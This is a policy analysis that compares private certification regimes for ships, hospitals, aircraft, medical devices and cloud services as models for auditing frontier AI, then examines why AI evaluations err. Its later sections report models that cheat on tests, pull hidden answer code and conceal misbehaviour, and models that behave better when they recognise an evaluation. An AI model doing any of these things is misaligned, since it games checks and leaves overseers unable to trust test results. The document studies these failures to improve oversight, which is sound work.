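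SOLAS, the main international convention on safety at sea, allows this delegation but limits it. Under the rule quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Rina* (2020), a flag state must at least give the society power to require repairs. If the society finds that a ship cannot sail without danger, it must ensure that the owner corrects the problem. If the owner doesn't, the society should withdraw the certificate and must notify the flag state immediately. The flag state must still "fully guarantee the completeness and efficiency" of the inspection, so it remains responsible for the work it delegates.

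Officials in foreign ports must accept a valid certificate unless they have clear grounds to believe that the ship's condition doesn't match it. If they have such grounds, they can keep the ship in port. A ship's certificate therefore works much like a rebuttable presumption, and it binds countries that had no part in choosing the classification society that issued it.

In December 1999 the tanker Erika broke in two off Brittany and polluted a long stretch of the French coast with heavy fuel oil. The ship sailed under the Maltese flag, and its classification society was Rina, an Italian body that had taken over from another society the year before. French courts found that Rina had been careless in renewing the ship's class certificate and convicted it of causing pollution, along with the oil company Total and two men responsible for the ship. France's highest court upheld the convictions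 in 2012. The EU tightened its rules on classification societies after the disaster. For instance, when a ship changes society, the old society must now give the new one the ship's records, which makes it harder for an owner to escape a strict surveyor.

Rina was also the classification society for the Al Salam Boccaccio '98, a Panamanian-flagged ferry that sank in the Red Sea in February 2006. More than 1,000 people died. Survivors and relatives sued Rina in Genoa, where it is based. Rina replied that it had certified the ferry on behalf of Panama and so shared the immunity that protects a foreign state from being sued.

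In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that acting for a state isn't enough to give a certifier the state's immunity. The certifier must also have used public powers, meaning powers that private parties don't ordinarily have. The Court saw no sign that Rina had. Rina worked for the shipowner under a commercial contract, checked the ship against requirements that others had set, and left Panama to choose and interpret those requirements. The Court added that if a ship can't sail after losing its certificate, the law imposes that penalty, not the certifier. The Italian court still had to confirm the facts and decide whether Rina was liable for the deaths.

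This reasoning fits a surveyor who measures the thickness of a steel plate against a written minimum. It fits less well where a certifier must make a broad judgement, such as whether an AI model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A certifier that can block a release based on such a judgement begins to look like a regulator. It might then have a better claim to immunity, but the public would also have more reason to want someone held accountable for its mistakes.

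### American hospitals and the inspections that checked the inspectors

Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older people, pays only hospitals that meet its health and safety conditions. A hospital can ask state inspectors to check that it meets them, or it can obtain accreditation from a private body such as the Joint Commission. The law "deems" an accredited hospital to meet the conditions, so the government starts paying it without first carrying out its own inspection.

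The government can still investigate complaints, and it sends state inspectors to a sample of hospitals shortly after the accreditor's visit. If these validation surveys find serious problems, the hospital loses its deemed status and comes under state supervision until it has fixed them. It may eventually lose its Medicare payments, though it can appeal that decision.

In *CMS Needs Additional Authority to Adequately Oversee Patient Safety in Hospitals* (2004), the Government Accountability Office reported on 500 hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission that state inspectors had checked in fiscal years 2000 to 2002. The inspectors found serious deficiencies in 157 of them (31%), meaning that each failed to meet at least one of Medicare's conditions. The Joint Commission had found no serious deficiency in 123 of those 157. About a quarter of the sampled hospitals therefore had a pass that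 the government's inspectors would not have given.

The figure probably overstates how often the Joint Commission was careless. Two teams can judge the same ward differently, and some problems may have appeared between the visits. Many of the missed deficiencies concerned the building, including fire safety, rather than medical care. The Joint Commission changed its inspection process in 2004, so the figure can't be applied to accreditors today.

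At the time, the agency in charge of Medicare couldn't withdraw the Joint Commission's special status, however many deficiencies the Commission missed, because Congress had written that status into the statute. Congress ended this arrangement in 2008, and since 2010 the Joint Commission has needed the agency's approval like any other accreditor.

### What frontier AI lacks, and what it could borrow

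Notified bodies, ship surveyors and hospital inspectors all work from detailed requirements that took decades to develop. AI evaluators have no comparable requirements for catastrophic risk. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors and a separate body to oversee them, modelled on the US body that supervises accountants.

AI systems also change much faster than ships or implants. A ship's hull corrodes over years, and an implant is supposed to stay the same for as long as the manufacturer sells it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. If every update needed a new certificate, the queue for evaluators could become much longer than the one for notified bodies.

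AI auditors would also struggle to catch a developer that deceived them as PIP did. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. Auditors today reach the lowest level at best, where they rely heavily on what the company tells them. They could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. If Alder gave its laboratory a version of the model with stricter filters than customers get, the laboratory might accurately report 1 helpful answer out of 100 while the version on sale gave 9.

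The lesson from PIP is to make unannounced checks of the product on sale. Alder's laboratory could open ordinary customer accounts and repeat some of its tests on them. It could also ask for records showing which version of the model Alder runs for customers, and check whether it matches the version it tested. Neither check requires a breakthrough in measuring catastrophic risk. They would show whether the pass applied to the product, though not whether the threshold of 2 was the right one.

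A government institute could also copy the hospital surveys by retesting a sample of models that private evaluators had passed and publishing how often it disagreed. Each retest should follow soon after the original test and use the same version of the model. Otherwise, nobody could tell a missed danger from a later change. There are only a few frontier developers, so a sample close to 500 would take years to build, but even a handful of retests could expose a careless evaluator.

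When the EU ran short of certifiers, it extended old certificates for medical devices that doctors had often used for years. That would be harder to do for frontier AI because a new model has no such record. A legislature that made certificates compulsory and faced a similar shortage would have to choose between delaying models and releasing them untested.

Finally, someone has to pay if the certificate is wrong. PIP's victims could sue TÜV, but the FRONTIER Act would rule out nearly all such suits against a verifier. If an AI developer went bankrupt after a catastrophe, people harmed by a certified model might have nobody left to sue.

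## Where does the state keep the final decision?

In Europe, a pacemaker can go on the market with a private certifier's approval. Under American law, a public official makes the final decision on airliners, most medical devices and the cloud services that federal agencies use. Others still do much of the checking, and the official may know only what they report.

### Who certifies an American airliner?

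*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) describes three certificates that a new airliner needs from the Federal Aviation Administration. A type certificate approves the design. A production certificate allows the manufacturer to build it. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual finished aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. A manufacturer that modifies an existing model can apply for an amended type certificate, and some older rules may then still apply.

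The FAA has too few staff to check everything itself, so the law lets it delegate. Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, fully in operation since 2009, the FAA authorises a company to set up a unit of its own employees, who decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of the company's aircraft meet the rules. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

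The FAA delegates certification work to the manufacturer rather than to a third party. Members of Boeing's ODA unit work for Boeing while representing the FAA, whereas a notified body is a separate business, though it depends on manufacturers for its fees. Delegation lets the FAA use engineers who know the product far better than any outsider, and aviation authorities elsewhere do the same. The FAA is supposed to delegate well-understood or low-risk items, stay directly involved with new or safety-critical ones, and review the unit's work before issuing the type certificate itself.

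### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

The FAA approved the first 737 MAX in March 2017 as an amended version of a design it had certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. In October 2018, false readings from that sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. The plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. The same failure killed 157 people on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019.

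In 2013, the FAA had delegated 28 of the project's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, and by March 2017 all of them, according to The Columbian, which cites a timeline by the Department of Transportation's inspector general.

In March 2016, Boeing managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS that could act at low speeds. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who gave permission learned of the redesign only after the first crash. The committee's staff could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

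The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but its certification engineers and the people who approved pilot training told the inspector general that they did not, according to Courthouse News. AIN (2020) reported that Boeing had also failed to submit certification documents describing the modifications.

The House committee's staff documented four occasions on which Boeing's authorised representatives, the employees acting for the FAA, failed to represent its interests:

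- In 2013, Boeing employees worried that calling MCAS a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training. They planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and a representative agreed.
- In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes a response within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and investigators found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.
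- In 2016, a representative raised concerns about repeated activation and faulty sensor data. Boeing colleagues dismissed the concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA.
- A representative knew that Boeing was delivering aircraft on which a warning about disagreeing sensors did not work, and did not tell the FAA.

Some of this did not break the FAA's rules, such as Boeing's failure to disclose the simulator result, which it had no duty to do. But the representatives also had reasons to keep quiet. In a Boeing survey from November 2016, 39% of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

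### Was delegation to blame?

The committee's Democratic majority staff concluded that excessive delegation had eroded the FAA's ability to oversee Boeing. An international panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities found that, with adequate FAA oversight, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety", as quoted by Quartz. In this case, however, the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. It also lacked the staff and expertise to oversee the changes, according to DW. The panel's report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), suggests examining whether the ODA process could be less bureaucratic, because paperwork may stifle communication.

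The panel's explanation is partly persuasive. Even if the FAA had kept every task, engineers who had never heard of the redesign could easily have missed the danger too. But the House evidence shows that the FAA was uninformed partly because of whom it relied on for information. The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts and sided with Boeing, for instance over lightning protection on the 787.

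A more independent checker might not have fixed another problem, a gap in the certification rules themselves. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. The international panel explained that an unsafe aircraft could get through that process because the rules for modified aircraft focused on the changed parts and the areas they affected, and did not require an analysis of how all the parts of the aircraft interacted. The panel warned that as systems become more complex, complying with every applicable rule does not necessarily ensure safety. Similarly, an auditor's confirmation that an AI developer followed its safety framework does not necessarily mean the system is safe.

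### The 2020 reform and Boeing's powers today

In December 2020, Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which kept delegation but limited it and required disclosure of safety-critical information. The FAA must now directly approve the members of a manufacturer's ODA unit and appoint safety advisors to communicate with them, according to AVweb's *Congress Passes “Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act”*. Elias adds that the Act makes it unlawful to put undue pressure on unit members or to give them work unrelated to their certification duties. Congress also repealed two 2018 provisions that directed the FAA to speed up certification, partly by making full use of delegation.

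The reform gives representatives a contact at the FAA and some protection if they speak up. But they still work for Boeing, which has commercial reasons to want a quick approval. The inspector general's office lists two of its 14 recommendations as open, including an update to the rule on modified aircraft.

The FAA also took back the last step of production, issuing airworthiness certificates. It stopped Boeing from issuing them for the MAX in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 because of quality problems. An inspector general's audit later found weaknesses in the FAA's own oversight of production of both models, according to *Duckworth Reacts to New Federal Report Detailing FAA’s Boeing Oversight Failures*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office.

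In September 2025, the FAA announced that it would again let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency (FAA, 2025). The agency reported that production quality findings were comparable whether it or Boeing issued the certificates, and it has let Boeing certify all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft since 20 July 2026 (FAA, 2026). In May 2025, the FAA had already renewed Boeing's broader Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) for three years.

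Alternating weeks is a sensible way to test a delegate, because it gives the regulator its own results for comparison. But Boeing knew it was being tested, and the FAA's announcement contains no figures. The comparison also covered only whether finished aircraft were fit to leave the factory. The fault in MCAS was part of the approved design, so a MAX built exactly as specified would have had it. Eight months of good airworthiness certificates are therefore weak evidence of how Boeing's representatives would handle another flawed design like MCAS.

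Boeing bore most of the legal consequences of the crashes. In January 2021 it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States, including $500 million for the victims' families. It later accepted liability in court for the Ethiopian crash. According to a chronology from Union College, a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, of deceiving an FAA official about MCAS. The FAA is largely shielded from liability. In United States v. Varig Airlines (1984), the Supreme Court held that people harmed in an accident could not sue the government for negligence over the way the FAA had chosen to spot-check a manufacturer's work.

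### Outside reviewers for medical devices

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the American market through a 510(k) application, in which the manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. FDA staff normally review the application, but since a 1997 reform, the manufacturer of an eligible device can send the application to an outside reviewer that the FDA has accredited. The manufacturer pays this reviewer a negotiated fee instead of the FDA's fee.

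The reviewer examines the evidence and sends the FDA its file with a recommendation. The FDA then has 30 days to decide. It may reject the recommendation but must then explain its reasons in detail to the manufacturer and the reviewer. On the scale of legal effect, this is close to a duty to follow the finding or publish reasons, except that the FDA explains itself to the parties rather than the public. The programme excludes the highest-risk class of devices.

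Outside reviewers have handled only a small share of 510(k) applications. One problem was that FDA staff often repeated the review, so a manufacturer could pay an outside reviewer and still wait for the agency to check the same evidence. In an agreement with industry that took effect in 2017, the FDA promised to end routine repeat reviews. It also promised to train reviewers better and to publish performance figures for those with enough completed applications, such as review times and how often a device turned out not to be equivalent.

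Those figures help manufacturers compare reviewers, but they are a poor measure of safety. Measuring safety would require comparing later recalls and injuries for similar devices, some reviewed by outsiders and others by FDA staff. A low rate of disagreement between the FDA and outside reviewers wouldn't be enough, since the FDA might have stopped looking closely. Ending repeat reviews saves time only to the extent that the FDA relies on the outside reviewer's work. Spot checks like those on accredited hospitals would show whether that reliance was justified.

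### How thorough must a review be to block a lawsuit?

A 1976 federal law prevents states from imposing requirements on medical devices that are "different from, or in addition to," the federal ones. A successful negligence claim can amount to such a requirement, because it makes the manufacturer liable for not using a safer design. In two cases against the device maker Medtronic, the Supreme Court considered whether federal clearance or approval blocked a patient's state-law claim.

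Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her Medtronic pacemaker failed. The FDA had cleared the device through a 510(k) application. In Medtronic v. Lohr (1996), the Supreme Court allowed her to sue because the FDA had checked whether the pacemaker was equivalent to an older device, not whether it was safe. A new device could pass even if it was as dangerous as the old one. The average 510(k) review took 20 hours, and the FDA had not required the pacemaker to have any particular design.

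Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) arose after a Medtronic balloon catheter burst during an operation to open Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The catheter had gone through premarket approval, the process for the riskiest devices, in which the FDA examines safety and effectiveness directly. The FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours on each such review. Once it had approved the design, Medtronic could not make changes that affected safety without permission. The Supreme Court held, by eight votes to one, that the approval imposed federal requirements on the device, and that a state court could not hold Medtronic liable for failing to meet stricter ones. A patient may still sue if the manufacturer broke the federal requirements, for instance by departing from the approved design.

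Justice Antonin Scalia argued for the majority that the FDA weighs a device's benefits against its risks, while a jury sees only the patient it injured and not those it helped. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, thought Congress had meant to stop states from running their own approval systems, not to deprive injured patients of compensation. Her objection matters most when the FDA makes a mistake, because the patient then bears the loss.

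The thoroughness of the review explains why these two cases came out differently, but a thorough review does not by itself protect a manufacturer from liability. The FAA can spend years on a type certificate, yet aviation law has no comparable clause for aircraft designs. In Sikkelee v. Precision Airmotive (2016), a federal appeals court held that FAA approval did not rule out a state product-liability claim over an engine part. A legislature has to decide that approval should protect the manufacturer, and a thorough review makes that decision easier to defend.

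The protection in Riegel is also rare. In 2005, the FDA cleared 3,148 devices through 510(k) applications and gave premarket approval to only 32. A device that an outside reviewer recommended is still a 510(k) device, so under Lohr patients can generally sue its manufacturer. By comparison, the near-total defence in the early draft of California's SB 813 was very generous, since no government body would have reviewed the model.

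### Signing for the remaining risk

Before a federal agency uses a cloud service, an official must authorise it. FedRAMP, a programme run by the General Services Administration, organises the security checks so that each agency need not repeat them. The cloud provider documents its security controls and hires an accredited assessor, who tests them and reports any weaknesses. An agency official then reads the file and can accept the remaining risk on the agency's behalf by signing an authorisation to operate.

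An official may accept a service whose assessment found weaknesses if the provider has a plan to fix them, or refuse a service that did well because the agency's data is too sensitive. The official's signature identifies who made that choice, which is harder to establish when a committee only "takes note" of an audit. Signing does not make the official personally liable for a breach. A provider that lied about its security may face a fraud claim from the government, and an assessor that did poor work may lose its accreditation.

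A 2022 law requires other agencies to presume that the security assessment behind a FedRAMP authorisation is adequate for their own use. Each agency remains responsible for its own security and still decides whether to authorise the service, so the presumption covers the evidence but not the decision about risk. An AI law could separate the two in the same way. Regulators in several states could accept a laboratory's finding that Alder's model gave 9 helpful answers out of 100 without having to agree that the limit should be 2.

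In 2019, the Government Accountability Office reported that 15 of the 24 agencies it surveyed did not always use FedRAMP when they authorised cloud services. One of them was using 90 services that had not been through the programme. Requiring an official's approval offers little protection if agencies can bypass the requirement without consequence.

FedRAMP is also changing how evidence reaches officials. The traditional route involves long written descriptions of security controls and periodic assessments. In March 2025, the General Services Administration announced a redesign called FedRAMP 20x, and it began testing the new process with providers that year. The redesign replaces much of the paperwork with automated checks that show whether important security measures are working, and providers no longer need an agency sponsor first. Each agency still decides whether to use a service.

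Automation suits a product that changes every week, and Brundage and colleagues want automated monitoring for the fast-changing parts of AI systems, alongside periodic deeper assessments. But a system can pass an automated check for months even though the check measures the wrong thing. Someone independent still has to examine the check, and the official has to know enough to ask about it.

### Formal authority and real authority

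In 1997, the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior with formal authority may know too little to choose well. The superior then accepts a better-informed subordinate's recommendation if their interests are similar enough, which gives the subordinate real authority.

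A simplified version of the model shows how this could work with a regulator and an evaluator. Let E be the probability that the regulator learns enough to judge a case independently, and e the probability that the evaluator does. If the two probabilities are independent, the evaluator's recommendation determines the outcome in a share of cases equal to

(1 − E) × e.

Suppose the evaluator understands 90% of cases. If the regulator independently understands 80%, the evaluator controls 18% of the decisions. If staff cuts reduce the share of cases the regulator understands to 10%, the evaluator controls 81%, although the finding would be advisory under the statute in both situations.

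The FAA had the legal right to refuse to certify the 737 MAX, but it had very little real authority over MCAS because the officials who needed to understand the system didn't know how it had changed. They relied on Boeing's representatives, whose interests differed from the FAA's more than the programme assumed. An FDA official with 30 days to decide and an agency official with a long cloud security file to review may be in a milder version of the same position. A Secretary of Commerce ruling on an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act might be too, if they had little evidence beyond a verifier's report.

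An advisory fail may also be harder to ignore than an advisory pass. If an official allows a release after a fail and people die, investigators will ask for the warning first. An official who relied on a pass can share the blame with the evaluator. This pushes officials toward caution, but the regulated company can push them the other way, as happened when FAA managers overruled their own experts. More expertise increases the regulator's real authority only if the people in charge are willing to use it.

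Closer supervision also has a drawback. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who expects to be overruled puts less effort into gathering information. An outside device reviewer who knew that the FDA would redo every review might reasonably do the minimum. A regulator can reduce this problem by repeating a random sample of evaluations in full and otherwise giving the evaluator's work considerable weight.

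A regulator of frontier AI would need the evidence behind an evaluator's verdict as well as the verdict itself. If it receives only a "fail", it can do little except accept or ignore it. If it also receives Alder's 100 test requests, the model's answers and access to the model, its staff can rerun the test and ask whether the 9 helpful answers would really help anyone build a weapon. The regulator also needs to know who chose the tests. Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information, which may give a developer more real authority than either the evaluator or the regulator.

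The state could also keep the final decision on standards. Brundage and colleagues propose a body to oversee AI auditors, and the government would give final approval to that body's standards. Officials would then make fewer decisions and have more time to understand each one, but they would depend on auditors to apply the standards properly in individual cases.

The table compares these three regimes with the three in which a private certificate itself opens the market.

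| Regime | Who tests or checks? | Who decides? | Who can override? | Who is liable for a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU medical devices | The manufacturer tests, and a notified body reviews the evidence. | The notified body | National authorities, if the device is dangerous or breaks the rules | The manufacturer, and the notified body if national law allows |
| Ships | A classification society | The society, usually on behalf of the flag state | The flag state, or a port that detains the ship | The owner, and sometimes the society |
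| US hospitals | A private accreditor | The accreditor, whose pass the government accepts | The government, after its own inspection | Normally the hospital |
| US aircraft | The manufacturer, including employees who act for the FAA | The FAA for the design; the FAA or an authorised manufacturer for each finished aircraft | The FAA, which can suspend a certificate or ground the aircraft | The manufacturer, and rarely the FAA |
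| US devices with third-party 510(k) review | The manufacturer tests, and an accredited reviewer makes a recommendation. | The FDA | The FDA, which can reject the recommendation or later order a recall | Normally the manufacturer, which clearance does not shield |
| US government cloud services | An accredited assessor that the provider hires | An agency official | The agency, which can withdraw its authorisation | The provider, if it broke its contract or lied; the agency bears the risk it accepted |

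## How accurate must an evaluation be before it decides a release?

A regulator that can judge few cases on its own will mostly follow the evaluator, so its decisions will be only as accurate as the evaluations. Nobody knows how often evaluations of frontier AI wrongly pass or fail a model, because measuring that would require knowing which models were unsafe. But research from 2025 and 2026 has identified several causes of error, and most lead to unsafe models passing.

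### What can current evaluations support?

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has one of the world's largest teams for testing frontier models. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published on 24 October 2024, it judged the science "too nascent" for independent evaluations to certify with confidence that a system is safe. It still valued outside tests for checking developers' claims and finding weaknesses that developers could fix. It also hoped to link each danger threshold to a set of tests and define in advance which results would cross it. A law that made results binding would need those definitions from the start.

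AISI does not seem to have revised this judgement since, based on the titles on its blog up to 26 October 2026. In July 2026 the international network of government institutes completed its first guidance on best practice, but AISI (2026) still put "open questions" in the headline of its report on the meeting. That month, AISI also reported finding models that cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

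How much a pass can support depends on how closely the auditor looked. The table sets out the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues propose, with cost estimates that they call very uncertain:

| Assurance | Length and access | What the auditor can catch | What can still escape | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months. The auditor queries the model with safeguards on and off, and sees some documents. | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
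| Moderate | Several months. The auditor sees some of the model's internals, interviews staff and reads decision records. | Carelessness; favourable results that the company picked out | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| High | Several years, with full access to models and processes | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
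| Very high | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor at the limited level might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. A regulator can't conclude from this that the system can't help. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) classes this as a problem of inference validity (which claims a measurement can support). It also discusses construct validity (whether the test measures the intended property) and ecological validity (whether the test resembles real use).

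Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance as the minimum for frontier AI and moderate assurance as the next goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they expected moderate assurance to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought the two higher levels might follow in 2027 if heavy investment in them began soon.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access that outside testers may have to a model. With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers, including from versions without safeguards. Grey-box access also lets them fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data) and see the probabilities behind its answers. White-box access lets them inspect and alter the model's internal computations.

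Charnock and colleagues suggest that white-box access may be suitable when the decision to release a model depends on the results. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried it on a model whose developer keeps it private. Goodfire's agreement to study the inner workings of OpenAI's models may begin to change that.

### Tests that stop too early

An evaluator has to draw out, or "elicit", what a model can do, and too little effort makes the model look weaker than it is. This can happen simply because the evaluator stops the model before it has finished. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, measures this effect. AISI estimates the longest cyber task that a model completes 80% of the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. It then varies the budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

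The estimate for the best models was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the hardest tasks first, and those matter most for a danger threshold. Models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete one simulated attack that AISI thinks would take an expert 20 hours.

If a law set the limit at 10 hours, a laboratory with the small budget would pass a model that a laboratory with the large budget would fail, although neither had made a measurement error. Even a large budget may be too small. In a separate study of simulated attacks on computer networks, AISI compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the model needed no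 special skill.

The problem is less serious in some fields. On a set of health questions, every model's score levelled off within the usual token budget. More tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written.

A low score is only a lower bound on a model's ability if more tokens would still raise it. A fail is more reliable than a low score, because a model that crosses the limit on a small token budget can normally cross it on a large one too. Evaluators can also overstate a model's ability, for example by refining their methods on the same tasks they later test it on. AISI avoids this by using separate tasks for each.

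### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often recognize when they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports the same ability in a study of 37 open models, which anyone can download. This matters for a release decision only if recognizing an evaluation changes how the model behaves.

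*The Evaluation Differential* summarises experiments in which OpenAI and Apollo Research changed a model's reasoning about its situation. The model took more covert actions when they suppressed this reasoning and fewer when they introduced reasoning about being in a test. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is direct evidence that recognising a test affects the result.

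*SayDo* (November 2026), a study of models that control simulated robots, gives some idea of the size of the effect. One model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause, because the episodes that arouse suspicion may differ in other ways. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that the correct response might be to refuse, but followed the instruction anyway.

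At these rates, a model that suspected a test in a fifth of episodes would score 36%, against 39% in ordinary use. That error would matter only near a threshold. But a model that always recognised the test would score 24%, and the evaluator might have no sign of the error. *SayDo* relies on reasoning that models display, and OpenAI's models displayed theirs too rarely for firm conclusions.

A good result on behaviour can therefore mean either that the model behaves well or that it has learned to avoid detection. METR (2026) raised this in June after evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated and concealed its misbehaviour. METR was partly reassured because OpenAI had noticed and reported the problems. If future models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, since the models could be hiding it.

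### A week with the model

Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, AISI and Apollo had a week or less to evaluate it. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. As Charnock and colleagues explain, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually run existing tests but lack the time to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. AISI's most thorough tests, which can include comparing how well people do a task with and without a model's help, can take several weeks.

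A rushed evaluation can fail a safe model as well as pass a dangerous one. An evaluator who lacks information about the model, or cannot repeat a test that gave a surprising result, may overestimate the danger. Charnock and colleagues expect better access for evaluators to reduce both kinds of error.

Longer tests can delay a release, and the developer may change the model during testing. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on an earlier, similar model, but it views the required degree of similarity as an open question. Developers and evaluators can negotiate these trade-offs as long as the result is advisory. If the law makes the result binding, it can hardly let the developer decide how long the test lasts.

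### Findings that expire

A model can become more dangerous even if the model itself doesn't change. Better tools consistently improved models' performance in AISI's cyber evaluations, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. Cheaper computing has a similar effect. If token prices fall far enough, ordinary users can afford a token budget that only a well-funded attacker could afford when the model was tested.

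Fine-tuning is a particular problem when a developer publishes a model for anyone to download. Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. In October 2026, AISI found this effective for open models that work with proteins, but "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". An evaluator who tested only the published version could pass a model that an attacker could then retrain. For this reason, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues argue in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that if users can fine-tune a model, the people who design its tests need equivalent access.

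The developer can also change the product by relaxing a filter or sending some requests to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. A failing result can become outdated too, for instance if the developer strengthens its filters the following week.

### One model, 11 hours or 270

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a verdict can depend on the scoring rule. METR gives models software tasks and estimates the length of task, again in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR scored the results in three ways:

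| How METR counted cheating | Estimated task length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

If a law forbade the release of models that score above 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under METR's standard rule and fail under either of the others. The pass would look statistically secure because the whole confidence interval is below 50 hours, but that interval doesn't include the uncertainty about which rule to use.

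Evaluators can count an attempt in which the model cheats as a failure, because the model has not shown that it can do the task. They can also count it as a success, because finding and exploiting a flaw in the test takes skill, and that skill might itself be dangerous. Discarding these attempts avoids the choice, but it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks.

METR did not regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other test scores OpenAI had shared and the general trend in AI progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed the model below even the lower High threshold. METR's conclusion may well be right, but it was an expert judgement based on many kinds of evidence. A statute that tied release to the measured number would have excluded most of that evidence.

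OpenAI also had a contractual right to block any conclusion in the evaluation that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### When is following the result the right choice?

Even an unreliable test can be worth following if one mistake costs much more than the other. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 models come up for release, of which 100 are unsafe, and a test gives these results:

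| Result | Unsafe models | Safe models | Total | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 80 | 45 | 125 | 64% |
| Pass | 20 | 855 | 875 | 2.3% |

Let L be the loss from releasing an unsafe model and D the benefit lost by withholding a safe one. After a fail, the model is unsafe with probability 0.64, so releasing it has an expected loss of 0.64 × L. Withholding it loses the benefit only if it was safe, which is an expected loss of 0.36 × D. Stopping is the better choice if

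0.64 × L > 0.36 × D, or L/D > 0.36/0.64 = 0.5625.

A fail is therefore a good reason to stop even when the harm from an unsafe model is only somewhat more than half the benefit of a safe one. The same comparison after a pass uses the 20 unsafe and 855 safe models among the 875 that passed. Releasing on the strength of the pass alone is right if

(20/875) × L < (855/875) × D, or L/D < 855/20 = 42.75.

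Without a test, the decision-maker could not tell the 100 unsafe models from the 900 safe ones, and should release them all only if L/D is below 9. The test therefore changes the right decision only when L/D is between 0.5625 and 42.75. In that range it can greatly reduce losses. At L/D = 10, following the test loses a total of 245 × D over the 1,000 models (20 unsafe models released at 10 × D each, plus 45 safe models withheld at D each). Withholding every model would lose 900 × D, and releasing every model would lose 1,000 × D.

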